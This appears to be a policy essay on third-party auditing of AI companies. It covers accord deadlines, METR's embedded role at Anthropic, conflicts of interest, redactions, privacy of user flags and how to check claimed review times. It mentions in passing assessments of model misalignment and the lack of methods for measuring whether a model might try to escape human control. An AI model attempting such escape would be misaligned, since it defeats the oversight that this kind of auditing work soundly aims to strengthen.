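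The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and the companies aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

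A company meets the auditing deadline by hiring an auditor. Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The list of commitments also doesn't include publishing the results. The board committees will probably meet before auditors hired in late December have much to report.

The scope also depends largely on whether OpenAI lists human review among its controls, as with the Digital Services Act audits. The January standards are for "technical" controls, which a company could take to mean only software and not the people who review flags.

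Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai also warns that an auditor might agree to a narrow scope, or might have helped design the controls under review. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so it would benefit from the stricter rules and accreditation that its chief executive recommends. The gaps are still real, and anyone can confirm that the list of deadlines doesn't address them.

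### Security, privacy and trade secrets

Companies have some good reasons to limit what assessors see and publish. Anthropic argues that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It presents giving a few evaluators deep access as a substitute for publishing everything.

Every outsider with access is another target for attackers. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key in March to its account for using public AI models and had systematically probed its systems in May. They tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

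To protect companies' secrets, METR's staff use code names for developers and keep a log of slips, as METR (2026) explained in February. METR also has a SOC 2 report, though only the less demanding Type 1. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

Privacy is a bigger problem for flags about users than for flags about models. Someone who told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts didn't agree to let an auditor read the conversation. An assessor can mostly check response times from flag numbers and timestamps, and would need the text only for a sample, to check that the reviewers had read it. Reading that sample on site, with names removed, seems a modest intrusion compared with the company's own review, which the user also didn't ask for.

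Anthropic told METR that the November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Trade secrecy would be a weak reason to redact response times. A rival can't train a better model by learning that Anthropic's staff decided 97% of alerts within an hour. If a company redacted such a figure on those grounds, readers could fairly suspect it was bad.

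### Who chooses the assessor

Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this, combined with METR's small staff and closeness to the industry, makes METR useless as a check. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In Gyges's view, an accountant with similar ties would probably have to decline the audit.

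Placing assessors in the office could make this worse. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the setup was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, said embedded auditors join the staff for Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise their friends. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reassigns its resident inspectors after some years for a similar reason.

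METR has less of a financial conflict of interest than an ordinary auditor. It is funded by donations and received commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. This means it doesn't depend on a fee from the company it assesses, the arrangement that went badly in Gujarat. But AI companies have given it free model access and tokens (computing credit for using their models), which it uses in its research. Losing those, or its place inside Anthropic, would hurt METR because its work depends on seeing new models.

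METR's record so far counts against the idea that it is captive. Gyges wrote in September, before METR called Anthropic's case on misalignment far from adequate. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks were low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An assessor who wanted only to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish either criticism. But METR did most of this work before its staff had spent long in Anthropic's offices, so it doesn't show how independent they will be after two years there.

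Anthropic compares the arrangement with resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison overstates METR's position, because a bank can't make its examiners leave, and they are backed by a regulator's legal powers. Anthropic may be trying to narrow this gap. According to EconoTimes, it aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support the funding, access and independence of such evaluators.

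Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also call for cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and for standard contract terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor.

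More assessment won't necessarily help the public. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. An audit that covers catastrophic risks but not self-harm flags could also be too narrow, because the company could advertise a good result to parents who assume the audit covered their children's conversations.

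### Too few assessors, and too little to verify

Assessing a whole AI company takes many kinds of expertise. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, and that auditors need to talk to staff, not just read documents. Six people can't match every role at a company of Anthropic's size. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said assessors' methods are inconsistent, which makes their results hard to compare.

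Checking the one-hour claim would take far less work. If comparing one flag with other records took ten minutes, one person could check 299 flags in about 50 hours. Confirming that the list of flags was complete would take longer and require an engineer who understood the detector, but it wouldn't require anyone who can judge whether a model is secretly planning something.

Some assessors doubt that the harder questions are ready for auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't usually make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

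Response times don't have that problem. The methods for checking them are old, and hospitals and phone companies have already made most of the mistakes to avoid. An assessor would first need a claim precise enough to be proved false. OpenAI's statement that it strives to review notifications in under an hour isn't that precise yet, so an auditor hired by 31 December could begin by asking the company to rewrite it.
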